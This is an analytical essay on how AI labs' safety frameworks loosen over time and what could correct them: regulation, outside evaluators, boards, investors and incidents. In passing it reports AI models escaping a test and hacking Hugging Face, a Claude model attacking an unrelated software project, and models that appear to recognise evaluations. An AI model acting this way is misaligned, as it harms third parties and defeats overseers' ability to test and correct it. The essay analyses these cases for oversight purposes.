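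This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept redefining the threshold to avoid it. Its policy lets it act on either what it observes or what it expects, so if it had wanted to avoid the threshold, it could have waited for proof. Instead, it acted on what it expected, nine days before its shares went on sale. But it made the determination in a long legal document, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Outsiders also cannot check the forecast behind the determination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers.

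Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans: to pursue ambitious security research, to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and to test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Anthropic had already carried out one of the plans. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared the system with people outside the company who were looking for flaws in its defences against biological weapons.

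It is less clear whether Anthropic now has to delay anything. Its promise about what it will do when it is in the lead applies if it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The filing does not give a date for the future models it mentions, and Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Under the 2025 policy, a delay would have depended on whether adequate protections were ready, but now it also depends on how far behind competitors are.

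### Comparing 2026 with 2023

The number of loosenings is weak evidence by itself. By the table's rough judgments, four of Anthropic's eight revisions were looser on balance, one was stricter, and three were mixed, minor or unclear. If each of the five clear cases had been equally likely to be looser or stricter, four or more would still be looser about 19% of the time. The count also gives the narrow change about insiders the same weight as the end of the promise to pause.

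Anthropic now tells the public more about its models than it did in 2023, subjects some of its reports to outside review, and has given its trust more power over those reviews. It has also dropped its promise to halt, regardless of what its rivals do, when its protections are inadequate. Better reports would help outsiders anticipate dangers, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

Access to the full reports is also limited inside the company. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to show the full version to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both reasons are reasonable, but Vaughan's account of NASA suggests a drawback, because fewer of the people who might object will have seen all the evidence.

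The end of the unilateral promise was too large and too public a change to count as drift. Drift is more plausible in the changes around it, especially to the competitor clause, which Anthropic widened in 2024 without mentioning it in the list of notable changes. Anthropic's rules for revising its policy might not catch another change like that, because they require the company to record how each version differs from the previous one, but not how much it differs from the first.

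## What could correct an AI lab whose revenue keeps rising

Foster Brothers' managers questioned their beliefs only after profits fell. An AI lab's managers may get no such warning, because revenue can grow for years while the lab's protections fall behind its models. Todd (2026) estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months, though the company says it is still growing rapidly. Even if revenue slumped, OpenAI's managers would probably learn more about the company's products and prices than about its protections.

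Anthropic had a small problem of this kind, which customers had no reason to complain about because the filter blocked too little. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and retroactively changed its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

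Johnson's theory also assumes that a firm can learn from a crisis in time. At worst, the firm fails, its shareholders and staff suffer, and its customers shop elsewhere. With an AI lab, the first clear sign that a protection was too weak could be an epidemic, or a model that nobody can stop. The lab might then transform itself completely, but this would not undo the harm.

A lab whose revenue keeps rising needs a signal other than revenue, and somebody who can make it act on that signal. The experience of firms that changed early suggests looking for written assumptions, outsiders with standing, organised dissent, and a trigger for review other than profit.

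### Whether markets and courts already do this

Perhaps AI labs need no other correction, because customers, courts and public opinion already punish unsafe labs. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic, which got the best grade for its safety framework in July 2026, had also been growing faster than OpenAI. OpenAI has shown that it cares about public opinion after an accident. Its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked California to toughen an AI safety law the company had opposed.

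But Anthropic's customers may simply have liked its models. In February it dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and its public offering in November was still enormous, which suggests that investors did not value the promise highly.

Market pressure discourages some harms more than others, because only customers can take their business elsewhere. A business whose files an AI model deletes will probably look for another supplier. But a person who catches an engineered disease may never have been a customer.

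Courts can make a lab compensate third parties it harms, but only up to what the lab owns. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. They would expect to save money by not spending $10 billion on a protection that removed the danger, even though it would prevent expected damage of five times its cost.

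Markets and liability probably do a good deal to prevent frequent, modest harms, but much less to prevent the rare, enormous ones that safety frameworks are mainly for.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The law applies most fully to these labs, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must explain how the lab sets capability thresholds, applies protections, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models used only by its own staff.

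New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended text, which copies most of these duties almost word for word. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but labs can follow it to comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
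|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a framework | Publish the new version and a reason within 30 days | The same | Send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

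Neither state's law stops a lab from openly weakening its framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, though they must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A lab that finds a promise inconvenient can publish a weaker one as long as it gives a reason, even a poor reason.

SB 53's duty to give a reason could still catch some drift. If the law had applied in October 2024, Anthropic would probably have had to justify its wider competitor clause. But the duty covers only a "material modification", which the law does not define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A lab also does not have to compare the new version with its first one, so it could make eight small revisions and give a separate reason for each.

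SB 53 may also discourage labs from promising much, because a lab with a strict framework can break the law by falling short of it. Violations are much harder to prove when a framework lists thresholds the lab "may utilize", as xAI's did, so a cautious lawyer would presumably recommend that wording.

The fines are small too. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The amendment cut New York's fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At OpenAI's rate of revenue, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.2 billion.

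The European code is also stricter about what a lab may do. Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria set beforehand, and to keep their frameworks state of the art. They still write the criteria themselves, but the AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can question it.

New York will create a permanent office inside its Department of Financial Services, which is something California lacks. The labs will fund the office, which can write rules and consider requiring more disclosure. From 2028 it must also report every year on any changes it thinks the law needs. A lab can't refuse to deal with this office the way it can with a consultant, so the office could become an outsider with real standing if it hires people who understand the models.

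In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53, OpenAI would have had no legal duty to keep that commitment.

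But only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that month that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California as still implementing the law. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

### What outside evaluators can see

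METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can notice what the public cannot. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and interviewed researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this access and METR's conclusions. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

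That figure is very uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their estimate that roughly 80% of the increase in October was due to AI was subjective. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two, near the middle of all these ranges, so a manager could honestly have argued either that it had been met or that it had not.

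METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report of August with the private version. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In effect, the public version had understated the acceleration, and nobody outside the company could have known this without seeing both.

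Anthropic had an argument for its wording, since according to the private version, the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a small gap between a lab's statements and its own evidence can open this way without anyone lying.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access that summer than METR had expected. So far, METR does not seem to have lost its role as an evaluator by criticising the company.

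METR's position is fragile, however. METR acknowledges that AI companies give it model access and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the assessment, and METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness because they relied on the agency for money and evidence.

Redaction limits what METR can pass on. Earlier in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with some noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic had a veto over the contents of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing. That review, however, drew only on the company's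 internal risk report. METR saw far more for the November assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The more an evaluator sees of how a lab builds its models, the less it may be able to publish, because more of what it sees would help a competitor. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Someone worried about a race between labs might well agree. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

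A government could see the evidence without publishing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. SB 53 has a weaker provision. Labs may redact trade secrets from the documents the law requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

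### Boards and staff

Unlike METR, a lab's board can stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, but it may be forced to reverse its decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A board that wanted to halt a profitable model would need the support of employees, many of whom own shares and so have a financial interest in its release.

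Directors also depend on managers for information. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large labs to set up an anonymous channel for employees to report danger. The lab must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. It must also give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its response.

The law forbids retaliation against employees who take a concern to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments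 narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Drift also gives a whistleblower little to report. Whistleblower protections cover reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law. An employee who believes that the lab's safety framework has lost half its force over three years, through revisions the lab properly published, has evidence of neither.

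Such an employee would do better working with colleagues, as Tesco's dissenters did. In a lab, a similar group might keep an up-to-date plan for how the company would operate if a model were delayed, including what the delay would cost and which customers would mind. If a test result then alarmed the board, the directors would already have a worked-out option for delaying the model. No law requires such a plan, and a chief executive could forbid it, but it would take few resources.

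### Investors

Securities law covers some things that safety law does not. Investors can sue a company that sells shares if it misleads them about something important. This is presumably why Anthropic included its changing view of its acceleration threshold in its filings.

Four days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public findings with the company's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and judged that it had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic had already warned investors by then, so METR and Cotra were not solely responsible for the announcement, though the filings and the assessment probably made it harder for the company to leave the question open.

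Investors want to know about risks to their money, however, and may see this one as good news. If AI is doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, the shares could be worth more, so a shareholder who learns about the threshold might push the company to go faster. Disclosure to investors is useful mainly because everyone else can read it too.

### Agreement among labs

Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise because it thought one lab pausing alone would achieve little. If that is right, an agreement among labs to slow down would be a better remedy than anything one lab could impose on itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

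On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing, for example, to produce less so that they can charge more, and an agreement to delay better models looks similar to customers. The purpose is different, but a lab might also find safety a convenient reason to compete less.

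Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the suit fails, it may make labs' lawyers nervous about any joint promise.

A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every lab. Labs would then not have to agree among themselves or judge one another's protections, which GovAI doubted they could do. Someone would still need to check compliance, and METR's pilot is encouraging here because four competitors gave the same evaluator access during the same month.

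### Incidents as small crises

Tesco's managers changed strategy after a campaign that nearly destroyed the company. A lab might learn from accidents that do far less damage, if it treats them as warnings.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

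Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that models might be aware of evaluations more often than the company believed. An incident like this is a good trigger for a review, but it is harder to tell from later tests whether the lab has fixed the cause.

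OpenAI's accident led METR to investigate how the AI agents had behaved, and led OpenAI to change its position on SB 53, California's AI safety law. The law had not covered the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The legislature had earlier passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, so California, like Tesco, had people with an alternative ready when the accident happened.

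SB 53's definitions leave a gap in what labs must report. A lab must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must report deception if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model's break-in to another company's computers could easily meet none of these criteria, although a regulator would want to hear about small failures of this kind.

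Waiting for larger failures is dangerous even if they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious failure in 50 is a catastrophe. If a lab changes course after its first serious failure, there is a 2% chance that failure was a catastrophe. If it explains away nine failures and acts on the tenth, the chance that at least one of the ten was a catastrophe is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). NASA took this kind of risk before the Challenger disaster, when it kept flying shuttles after finding eroded seals.

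A lab could guard against drift by deciding in advance which kinds of incident will stop a release until somebody outside the team has investigated. This would give it a trigger for correction other than profit, and one that is harder to dispute than a trigger chosen after an incident. But the rule only helps if small failures come before large ones. With hacking they probably do, because an escaped model can break into one company before it breaks into a thousand. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon may cause a disaster without any smaller incident first.
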